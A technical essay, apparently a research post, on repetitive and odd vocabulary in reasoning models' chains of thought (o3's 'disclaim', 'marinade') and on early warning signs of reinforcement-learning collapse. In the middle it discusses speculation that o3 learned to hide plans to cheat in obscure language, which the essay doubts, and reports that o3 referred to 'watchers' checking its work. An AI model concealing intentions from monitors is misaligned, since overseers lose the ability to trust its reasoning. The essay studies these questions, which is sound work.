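One explanation, often called vestigial reasoning, is that the repeated words happened to accompany rewarded answers. All tokens in a successful rollout get the same credit, so training reinforces the repeated words even if they didn't contribute to the answer. 1a3orn compares them to the socks an athlete keeps wearing because he once won in them.

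An experiment with loan applications shows how reasoning can become vestigial. A model reads an application, writes its reasoning, then approves or denies the loan. Suppose the hidden rule behind the reward is to approve Canadians and deny Americans. Early in training, the model approves some Canadians by chance, perhaps after reasoning about their income. The update reinforces both the approval and the remarks about income. Gradually the model learns the real rule, which is simple enough to apply when it answers, without first writing about nationality. The written reasoning then no longer affects the reward, so nothing pushes the model to remove it.

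When the experimenters made the trained model answer immediately, it gave mostly the same answers. Accuracy fell slightly, possibly because the model had not been trained to answer that way.

In another version, the rule was to approve applicants whose net income was negative. A model that discusses income will usually argue for approving people with higher incomes, which is wrong here, so training favoured reasoning that left income out. That reasoning affected the answer for a while and became useless only once the model could apply the rule without it.

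Appearing alongside right answers isn't enough to make a word spread in o3's reasoning. If o3 is right equally often with and without the repeated "disclaim", rewarding right answers neither encourages nor discourages the repetition on average. The repetition could still spread by luck, or because training reinforced similar text elsewhere and the same weights produce both. Otherwise, it must have helped at some stage or come from another part of the training.

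The best evidence that training can reinforce accidental nonsense comes from *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a 32-billion-parameter coding model. Schoen, commenting on 1a3orn's typology, quotes the report's observation that gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer early in training, but can increase later "when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced", especially in software-engineering agents. It is unclear from the quoted sentence whether the gibberish was repetitive. The finished model solved 65.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering benchmark, so any gibberish reinforced in training didn't ruin it.

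### Pressure to use fewer tokens

Andresen suggests that o3's language drifted partly because plain English wastes tokens. Each token costs money and takes time to generate, and a reward that penalises length would favour a compressed private language. This could explain missing articles or a familiar word used with a new, denser meaning, but it can't easily explain ten copies of "disclaim", which use more tokens without adding information.

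A small, informal experiment is also evidence against compression. It measured the entropy of token frequencies in models' reasoning, which is higher when a model uses different tokens more evenly. If training packs more information into each token, this entropy should rise. For Qwen3-4B, it was about 0.7 bits (0.5 nats) lower in the version trained with reinforcement learning than in an instruction-tuned version told to think before answering. Qwen3-8B's reasoning also had markedly lower entropy than ordinary answers or text from the base model.

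The experimenter called this weak evidence, and none of these models was o3. Reinforcement learning might first remove decorative variety, which lowers entropy, and compress the remaining language later. Testing that would require checkpoints from throughout training, and the experimenter found no suitable public set. The measure also differs from policy entropy because it counts words regardless of context. A text that kept repeating a few words would score low, so the result fits repetition at least as well as it fits plain, economical prose.

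*The unintelligibility is ours* tested compression more directly by counting tokens in the reasoning of DeepSeek V3.2, which DeepSeek trained with a length penalty. On long puzzles about animals, the model began to abbreviate their names, for example "Dog" to "Dg", even though "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two. One passage took 92 tokens in this shorthand and would have taken 89 with the words written out. 1a3orn concludes that the model was imitating human notes, not inventing a more efficient language. A length penalty could still have encouraged that style, even if some of the abbreviations didn't save tokens.

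### Side effects of safety training

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company teaches its o-series models the text of its safety rules and trains them to reason about those rules before answering. Part of this training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example reasoning. This changes the chain of thought more directly than rewarding the final answer, which affects the reasoning only indirectly.

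In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined versions of o3 from before any safety training. Their excerpts of the models' reasoning already contain "illusions", "vantage" and "parted" in strange places, but no long repetitions. Schoen, who has read o3's reasoning from several stages of training, concludes that the safety training largely caused the increase in repeated words, a finding he says surprised him.

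If he is right, reinforcement learning produced much of the odd vocabulary, and imitation turned it into loops. The example reasoning might already have contained these words, but that is a guess. The evidence is limited because OpenAI released only a few transcripts from the earlier stage and the post doesn't compare rates of repetition before and after safety training.

*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* makes a stronger accusation, speculating that OpenAI penalised o3 for openly planning to cheat and so taught it to hide its plans in obscure language. The word counts don't fit this well. "Marinade" was 6,943 times as common as in ordinary text when o3 was tested for alignment, but 8,344 times as common when it answered science questions, where it had little to hide. A commenter on the post adds that o3's reasoning was about as useful for detecting misbehaviour as o4-mini's,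 which would be surprising if o3 had learned to conceal its intentions.

### Whether the words do any work

Some of o3's unusual words clearly have meanings. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" during reinforcement learning. The words were rare at first, then became more common and referred more often to whoever or whatever might be checking the model's work. But these words appear individually in readable sentences, so they don't show that "disclaim" repeated ten times means anything.

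Repeated words could also help the model without meaning anything. Jozdien, a researcher who commented on 1a3orn's typology, suggests that each extra token gives the model another round of internal computation before it must answer. 1a3orn suggests that nonsense might help the model abandon a line of thought that isn't working, since text from further back influences it less. The passage that ends with "Let's step back" fits this idea, but that loop could also have ended by chance.

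Removing or replacing the repeated words could help distinguish these explanations. The predictions for deletion below follow 1a3orn, and those for replacement are inferences.

| If the repeated words are... | Deleting them | Replacing them with neutral filler |
|---|---|---|
| Leftovers | Little or no loss of accuracy | Little or no loss |
| Extra computation or a mental break | Some loss | Little loss |
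| A compressed language | Large loss | Large loss |

A small loss would be hard to interpret, because deletion also leaves the model with text unlike what it would normally write. A fair test would therefore include a control in which the experimenters delete a similar amount of ordinary text.

No published experiment appears to have done this with o3. OpenAI doesn't give users the raw reasoning, and its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b doesn't show the same vocabulary. One user put some of the odd words into a request for a sudoku puzzle, and o3 ignored them but remarked on other random words. Another user repeated the test and found a much less clear difference. Both users saw only summaries of the reasoning, and words in a prompt may work differently from words the model writes itself.

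The closest experiment on other models is in Jozdien's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Jozdien cut the reasoning off once it became illegible, and accuracy fell by 53%. This suggests that something after the cut was useful. But the cut also removed any readable reasoning that came later, so the result doesn't show that the illegible words themselves improved accuracy.

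Some of the illegible text may also have come from a technical fault. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran the tests of DeepSeek's R1 on another company's servers. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and none of the new responses was gibberish. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. Jozdien accepted that a faulty set-up had probably contaminated the R1 results and that the paper didn't support some of its claims. He still thinks illegible text may be of some use to models, even if readable reasoning would help them more.

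The disagreement about o3 is fairly narrow. 1a3orn regards the repetition as a flaw that better training would remove, and nostalgebraist thinks the loops do nothing useful. Schoen agrees that long identical repetitions almost certainly have no function, but maintains that the odd text around them often serves a purpose. In one informal test, o3 wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times while trying to interpret a string of words it often uses. Even if some of those words have a use, the last repetition probably added nothing.

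### Why o3 may have avoided collapse

Repetition seems to have persisted in some later models. A reader of *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, which reports that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5, and that these tokens were more frequent when the newer model's reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. So a model that sometimes loops can still be good enough to deploy. But companies don't release models from runs that have collapsed, so we can't tell from deployed models how often repetition stays at a tolerable level.

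Any explanation of o3's stability is conjecture, because OpenAI hasn't published the details of its training. The repetitions may have made no difference to the answers, in which case reinforcement learning would not have consistently rewarded or penalised them. The length limit may also have removed the worst loops.

If safety training introduced most of the loops, o3 may have stayed usable partly because that training worked by imitation and never rewarded them. Supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed set of examples, so if 1% of them contain loops, the model learns to loop about 1% of the time. Unlike in reinforcement learning, the model's own loops don't enter the training data, so they can't multiply.

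The type of task may also have helped, because a guess made after a loop is far less likely to be correct in difficult mathematics or programming than when a judge is choosing between two answers.

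## Signals that appear before the collapse, and how to act on them

A few loops in a log don't mean that a run is about to fail, since OpenAI's o3 kept working although it sometimes repeated itself. The danger is a reward that makes loops more common. Training logs can show this happening before the reward or accuracy drops, but only if the team records which repetitive rollouts earned the reward.

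### What to log

Training software already produces most of the useful numbers, including the gradient norm, which is the overall size of an update before any limit applies.

| Signal | What a change can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition among rewarded rollouts | The reward may be reinforcing loops | Loops reworded each time |
| Truncation rate among rewarded rollouts | Loops that follow an accepted answer | Loops that stop early |
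| Share of groups with no reward spread | How many prompts give the policy nothing to learn from | Whether the tied rollouts are right or wrong |
| Response length | Loops if it rises, empty or over-short answers if it falls | Nonsense of ordinary length |
| Policy entropy | Near-identical or near-random text | Loops mixed with uncertain text |
| KL divergence from the reference model | Drift, especially in short answers | Long loops, which add little per token |
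| Gradient norm | Oversized penalties or software faults | Loops that earn ordinary rewards |
| Accuracy on held-out problems | Real damage | Problems that haven't yet affected the answers |

The repetition rate for a whole batch can hide the start of a collapse. Suppose that 300 of 512 rollouts earn the reward, and that 21 of the other 212 repeat themselves. If six rewarded rollouts then begin to loop, the overall rate rises from 4.1% to 5.3%, which looks like noise, but the rate among rewarded rollouts rises from 0 to 2%. PURE plotted correct and incorrect responses separately, which made its pseudo-positive samples visible. In a judge, the rate among rewarded rollouts may never be zero because some looping rollouts guess the right verdict, so it needs to be compared with a baseline from a healthy part of the run.

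Reward spread shows how much of a batch still affects the update. If each rollout earns the reward with probability $p$, all $g$ rollouts in a group tie with probability $p^g + (1-p)^g$. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate that more than half of groups of eight tie once $p$ falls below 8.3%. The formula is symmetric, so the same happens when $p$ rises above 91.7%, which a judge could well reach on easy pairs.

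Training reward alone is a poor warning sign. Verma describes a case in which it climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When reward and accuracy diverge like this, Verma's guide recommends looking first at the reward's separate components and the model's behaviour. If entropy collapses and then explodes, the guide suggests checking entropy, reward spread and response length together.

### Strange openings and changes in length

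*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) reports a simple warning sign of collapse, which is that the model starts to produce repetitive and nonsensical text. The team used GRPO to train QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, to write fast programs for graphics chips. The model had four turns per attempt and revised its program after seeing test results. In longer runs, the nonsensical text, which the team calls junk, appeared first in the last turn and then spread to earlier turns before the model collapsed.

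Before training, QwQ-32B always began its reasoning with "Okay,". After 40 training steps, it sometimes began with variants such as "Okay Amigos" or "Okay Holy crap". The team tracked the share of responses without the usual opening, which they called the "not okay ratio". This ratio started to rise around step 48, and junk appeared 15 steps later.

The opening word doesn't affect whether a program runs fast, so the reward doesn't directly push the policy to change it. If the word changes, updates aimed at other tokens have probably begun to affect unrelated text. The check takes almost no effort, but the evidence comes from one model. A team with a different model would have to find its own marker, such as the heading that a judge normally writes above its criteria.

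A KL penalty slowed learning in these runs without making them more stable. Two other changes delayed the junk until step 100: dividing the loss by a constant instead of by each response's length, as Dr. GRPO does, and limiting the gradient norm to 0.05.

In *T1*, by Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025), the share of overlong responses was a clearer signal than accuracy. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, normally with a reward of -1 for repetitive, overlong or garbled responses. Without this penalty, the share of overlong responses on a 500-problem test rose from 0% at step 40 to 4.1% at step 80 and 16.3% at step 120, while accuracy was 79.0%, 79.2% and 76.4%.

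If the model answered each problem once, the last drop in accuracy is about as large as its sampling error, while the rise in overlong responses is more than six times its sampling error. But the share of overlong responses at step 80 would not have been enough to predict trouble, because the run with the penalty had 2.6% at that step and its accuracy later improved.

Hou and colleagues also saw the policy generate fluent text that made little sense, which raised entropy considerably. A repetition filter would miss such text, so they added a perplexity-based filter and rules for detecting low-quality text.

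Falling response length can also be a warning. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model for short, correct solutions. In some runs, they also applied a length term to wrong answers, with the weights shown below. Accuracy is measured on MATH-500, and length is the average number of tokens per response.

| Run | Length at step 200 | Length at step 400 | Change | Accuracy at step 400 | Start of collapse |
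|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 5,142 | 4,678 | -9% | 88.6% | None by step 1,200 |
| Correct answers only, another random seed | 4,753 | 2,778 | -42% | 87.8% | Step 600 |
| Wrong answers weighted 0.01 | 4,666 | 2,879 | -38% | 87.8% | Step 600 |
| Wrong answers weighted 0.05 | 4,793 | 3,366 | -30% | 88.0% | Step 800 |
| Wrong answers weighted 0.10 | 5,111 | 3,874 | -24% | 86.8% | Step 1,000 |

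At step 400, accuracy barely distinguished these runs, but the faster a run's responses had shrunk, the sooner it collapsed. No single threshold for shrinkage separates the stable run from the collapsing ones. The stable run's responses shrank by 24% between steps 600 and 800, as much as those of the slowest collapsing run, yet its accuracy was still 84.4% at step 1,200. In the runs that collapsed, responses became too short to solve the problems, and none of the collapses involved loops.

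*Ring-lite* (2025), from the Ling Team at Inclusion AI, reports that response length varied sharply from step to step before the gradient norm spiked and the reward collapsed. The team attributes this to erratic updates, caused by the number of tokens differing from one update to the next. Using a fixed number of tokens per update kept length, gradients and reward steadier than GRPO did.

The team had also removed multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions from its training data because a model can guess the answers too easily. A judge choosing between two answers faces this kind of question on every prompt.

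### Entropy before training

The Ling Team also found that models that had made more passes through the examples in supervised fine-tuning had lower entropy, and their reward collapsed sooner in reinforcement learning. This held for both a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, and an ordinary Qwen model.

Stopping fine-tuning early also hurt performance. After reinforcement learning, the Qwen model averaged 36.6 on four benchmarks if it had been fine-tuned for one pass, 54.3 if for three and 51.0 if for nine. Longer fine-tuning changes much besides entropy, so these runs don't show that low entropy caused the collapses.

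Aphale and Liu turned this idea into a test. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model for between 1.0 and 5.8 passes over the training data, then measured the entropy of only the first token of its responses to 40 problems. This takes one calculation per problem and no sampling. With more fine-tuning, entropy fell from 0.227 to 0.120 nats, while the share of problems solved in one attempt rose from 15.1% to 18.7%. A team choosing a starting model by its score would pick the one with the most fine-tuning.

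That choice did worst in reinforcement learning. Its best score for solving a problem within ten attempts was 48.1%, compared with 80.6% for the model with one pass. In one closely examined run, the worst starting model's ten-attempt score fell from 52.7% at step 50 to 17.6% at step 200. By then it solved 2% of problems in a single attempt. At that rate, 85% of groups of eight attempts would tie.

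The proposed warning has two stages. The first flags a starting model with entropy below 0.18 nats. The second flags a run that loses more than half its entropy between steps 10 and 150. Stopping at step 150 would save 62.5% of the steps in a 400-step run, but the worst run was already well into its decline by then.

Both stages missed the model with 3.8 passes, which had the second-lowest peak score. The first stage also flagged the model with 1.9 passes, which had the second-highest peak and did best in a larger final test. Aphale and Liu chose the thresholds using these same runs and don't present them as universal. On a DeepSeek coding model, the first stage raised no alarm on average results, and all four versions improved.

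Artificially raising entropy made results worse. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned the most heavily trained Qwen model with label smoothing, which moves some probability evenly to every token in the vocabulary. The added entropy came from tokens unrelated to the problem. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 60% of problems in one attempt, but during that training its ten-attempt score never exceeded 21.4%.

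### Why entropy alone misleads

Entropy can move in either direction as a policy gets worse, as the confidence-trained policies and the search agents showed.

Entropy may not change at all. *RAGEN-v2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues) reports a failure called template collapse in agents trained on puzzles, mathematics, web shopping and other tasks. The reasoning varies between attempts at one problem but would fit any other problem equally well. A judge with this failure might write ten differently worded paragraphs about clarity and completeness without mentioning anything in the answers. Each paragraph could have high entropy, and a repetition score would not detect the problem.

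To detect this, Wang and colleagues estimate the mutual information between prompt and reasoning, meaning how much the reasoning reveals about which prompt it answers. Let $X$ be the prompt and $Z$ the reasoning. The total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The last term measures the variety of outputs for the same prompt, which ordinary entropy charts track. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ can fall to zero while that term stays high.

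The estimate uses rollouts from an ordinary training batch. The trainer calculates the log-probability of each piece of reasoning after every prompt in the batch. The reasoning counts as a match if it is most probable after its own prompt, and the share of matches is the retrieval accuracy. For example, a judgment of pair 1 is a match if its log-probability is -210 after pair 1, -260 after pair 2 and -255 after pair 3. If the values are -210, -209 and -211, the text fits all three pairs about equally well, and it counts as a miss because pair 2 scores highest. With 64 prompts, pure templates would score about 1.6%, the level of chance.

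A finer version compares the log-probability after the right prompt with the average over all $N$ prompts:

$$\frac{1}{|Z|}\left(\log p(Z \mid X_{\text{own}}) - \log \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(Z \mid X_j)\right)$$

The first judgment above scores 1.10 nats and the template scores -0.31 nats before division by the length $|Z|$. The score cannot exceed $\ln N / |Z|$, so its maximum falls as responses get longer, even if the reasoning is just as specific. Retrieval accuracy is easier to interpret when length is changing.

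Across runs with different settings, the best version of the measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with -0.11 to -0.14 for entropy. A correlation of +0.39 is moderate, so the measure can't predict collapse by itself. Wang and colleagues report that the measure fell well before performance did, but they don't give a lead time in steps. Entropy can also be informative, since it spiked as retrieval accuracy dropped in the run they plot without any fix.

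One explanation for template collapse is that it comes from prompts on which all rollouts earn similar rewards. The reward then contributes little to the update, while the KL penalty and entropy bonus still affect it as strongly as before, regardless of what the prompt contains. Training only on prompts with more varied rewards raised average success for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 67.6% to 74.5%.

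Retrieval accuracy would probably catch a judge that writes nothing but "the", since such text is equally likely after any prompt. It would miss a judge that repeatedly copies a sentence from one answer, because the copied sentence identifies the prompt. A few sensible opening sentences could also produce a match, even if thousands of repeated words follow. Retrieval accuracy therefore complements a repetition score but can't replace it.

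### When the software is at fault

Most teams use one program to sample rollouts quickly and another to calculate updates. Even with the same weights, the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, for example because they round numbers differently. The trainer then calculates updates from text that was sampled with slightly different probabilities from its own.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) blame this mismatch for four failed GRPO runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that used tools. After a period of stable learning, the gradient norm exploded and the model collapsed. The usual fixes didn't help. Some of the runs made only one update per batch, so reusing old rollouts couldn't explain every failure.

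A team can check for a mismatch between the sampler and the trainer by saving the sampler's probability for each token and comparing it with the trainer's before any update. Swift's *training inference mismatch*, a documentation page for a training library, explains how the library can use these saved values. With identical weights, the ratio of the two probabilities should be close to 1. The software is a plausible cause if the ratio drifts away from 1 before repetition increases, while the reward is the more likely cause if rewarded repetition increases and the ratio stays near 1.

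Loops should cause little mismatch by themselves, because their tokens are nearly certain. A difference of 0.1 in log-odds between the two programs changes a probability of 0.01 by about 10%, but a probability of 0.99 by only 0.1%. An entropy explosion increases the mismatch by filling the rollouts with unlikely tokens, so the mismatch may be a symptom of the instability.

*Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that mismatch and gradient noise grew together during training. The 2026 version of the study reports that smaller updates can suppress the mismatch, which means it isn't just a fixed rounding error.

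A rerun gives stronger evidence of the cause than the order of events does. The team can restart from a checkpoint before the spike, using the same numerical precision for sampling and training. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that sampling in 8-bit precision and training in 16-bit produced a mismatch that grew with the size of mixture-of-experts models, and that using 8-bit precision for both removed the part due to rounding. If the collapse returns even with matched precision, the reward becomes the most likely cause.

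The team can also check for a fault in the reward without any training, by rerunning the reward rule on saved looping outputs to see whether they still earn full reward.

### Loops that the sampler doesn't show

A training log covers only text sampled at the training temperature. Pipis and colleagues found that loops are often more common at lower temperatures. Many users run models at these lower temperatures, but a high training temperature can keep loops out of the training data, where the reward would otherwise penalise them.

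In *Typhoon OCR 2*, Nonesung, Nitarach and colleagues (2026) trained models to transcribe documents. They tested sampling settings before training because the reward can only penalise failures that appear in the samples. For their 2-billion-parameter model, they used a temperature of 0.8 and gave no reward to responses that hit the length limit.

At the start of that run, 2.2% of responses hit the limit, or about 1.4 of the 64 in each step. If a higher temperature had reduced this to 0.05%, only about one response every 31 steps would have hit it. The log would have shown little sign of the loops, and the reward could have done little to discourage them.

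In tests where the model always chose the most likely token, supervised fine-tuning raised the number of looping pages from 3.0 to 10.3 out of 320, and reinforcement learning then cut it to 2.3. Policy entropy stayed broadly stable throughout the reinforcement learning, so an entropy chart would have shown neither the looping nor its decline. The smaller model, trained at a temperature of 0.6, improved less, from 12.8 looping pages to 8.5, but other settings also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of temperature.

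Training at a low temperature is also risky. In the T1 experiments, runs at 1.0 or below often collapsed within a few steps, and 1.2 gave the best results. Hou and colleagues suggest that a policy that has started to loop can't recover at a low temperature because it rarely samples anything coherent. One way to manage both risks is to train at a temperature that keeps the run stable and regularly test the model on a few hundred prompts at the temperature users will choose.

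### Which signal moved first

The table compares the warnings from these runs with those from the earlier runs. Where a study measured its signals only at intervals, the true lead time could be shorter or longer.

| Run | Earliest reported signal | What followed | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PURE's general-purpose Qwen policy | Repetition in answers marked correct | Reward and accuracy fell | Within five updates |
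| Policy writing graphics-chip programs | Unusual opening words | Repetition and nonsense | 15 steps |
| T1 policy without a penalty | More overlong responses | Accuracy fell | Up to 40 steps |
| Policies rewarded for short solutions | Rapidly shrinking responses | Accuracy fell | 200 to 600 steps |
| Heavily fine-tuned coding model | Low entropy before training | Scores fell after step 50 | At least 50 steps |
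| Ring-lite | Swings in length, then gradient spikes | Reward collapsed | Not stated |
| Agents with template reasoning | Falling mutual information | Success rate fell | Not stated |
| Search agents | Rising entropy and garbled text | Word-level repetition | Not stated |
| Policy rewarded by a small answer-checking judge | Surge in training reward | Accuracy collapsed | Not stated |
| Policy rewarded for empty openings | Shorter responses, rising KL divergence | Almost no real answers | Not stated |
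| Tool-using policies with mismatched software | Exploding gradient norm | Model collapsed | Not stated |
| Judge rewarded for matching critiques | Repeated critiques and longer responses | Verdicts got worse at the same time | None visible |
| R1-Reward judge | Order of failures unclear | Collapse around step 150 | Not stated |

Only the last two rows concern a judge in training, and neither gives a usable lead time. Most of the other warnings come from teams that looked back at a failed run and found a measurement that had changed early. To know how often a signal gives a false alarm, they would also need to report it for runs that did not collapse. The stable run with shrinking responses and the T1 run with the penalty are two of the few such comparisons, and in both, a worrying reading was not followed by collapse.

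Repetition among rewarded rollouts gave the least warning before the collapse, but it is the most direct sign that the reward reinforces loops. The slower signals are better used as reasons to investigate further.

### A monitoring rule on invented numbers

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a judge in training writes 320 judgments at each step, eight for each of 40 pairs, and about 200 of them earn the reward. The team wants to notice when 1% of the rewarded judgments are loops.

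If a steady 1% of rewarded judgments contain loops, someone who reads $n$ of them at random will miss every loop with probability $0.99^n$. A 95% chance of finding at least one therefore requires reading 299 judgments. At 20 per step this takes 15 steps, whereas the PURE run collapsed in five. A program that checks all 200 rewarded judgments in each step needs only two steps. In the PURE run, however, even a program would have needed six, because the verifier could mark at most about 51 responses correct per step.

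The program needs a definition of a loop. Nonesung and colleagues flag any output in which a phrase repeats 15 or more times in a row, and any long output that a standard compression program shrinks to less than 8% of its original size. Suppose a similar check wrongly flags one sound judgment in 200, perhaps because the judgment quotes a long table. Normal training would then produce about one flagged judgment per step, and an alarm set at five flagged judgments per step would go off by chance about once in 270 steps.

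Suppose loops reach 1% of rewarded judgments and double at every step, and the program catches all of them. The table shows the chance of having noticed the loops by each step.

| Step | Rewarded judgments that loop | Reading 20 per step | Alarm at five flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 2% | 45% | 64% |
| 3 | 4% | 76% | 98% |
| 4 | 8% | 95% | Over 99% |

The alarm would almost certainly go off by step 3 of a five-step collapse. It would be much worse at detecting a slow rise, so the team adds another alarm that goes off at 75 flagged judgments over 50 steps, where 50 flags would be usual. That alarm would catch a rise of a quarter of a percentage point in the share of judgments flagged about half the time.

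Suppose the alarm goes off at step 243. Someone on the team reads the flagged judgments to check whether they are real loops, and also reads 20 unflagged ones in case they contain reworded repetition. The loops are real, so the team pauses the run and samples 2,000 more judgments from the current policy. Sixty of them loop, and 52 of those (87%) earn the reward, compared with 62% of ordinary judgments, so the reward favours loops. If only 30 of the 60 (50%) had earned it, training would on average already have been making loops rarer, and the team could have resumed the run.

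The team also compares the sampler's probabilities with the trainer's and finds no unusual gap. It then looks at how the 52 loops earned their reward. The program that extracts verdicts accepts the right label anywhere in the text, and most of the loops mention both "A" and "B". The team changes the rule to accept only a verdict on the last line and rescores the 60 saved loops. Now 29 earn the reward, about as many as guessing would produce. Filtering out the flagged loops would have been a weaker fix, as it was in the PURE run.

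Finally, the team chooses a checkpoint. The latest is from step 240, but loops may already have been spreading by then, so the team goes back to step 220, when the program was still flagging about one judgment per step. Going back further than seems necessary is safer, since the earlier of Jin and colleagues' two self-certainty checkpoints recovered better.

Saved checkpoints also mean that a team loses less work when an alarm comes late. If the judge had collapsed before anyone read the samples, the team would have lost some computing time but could still have restarted from step 220 with the repaired reward.
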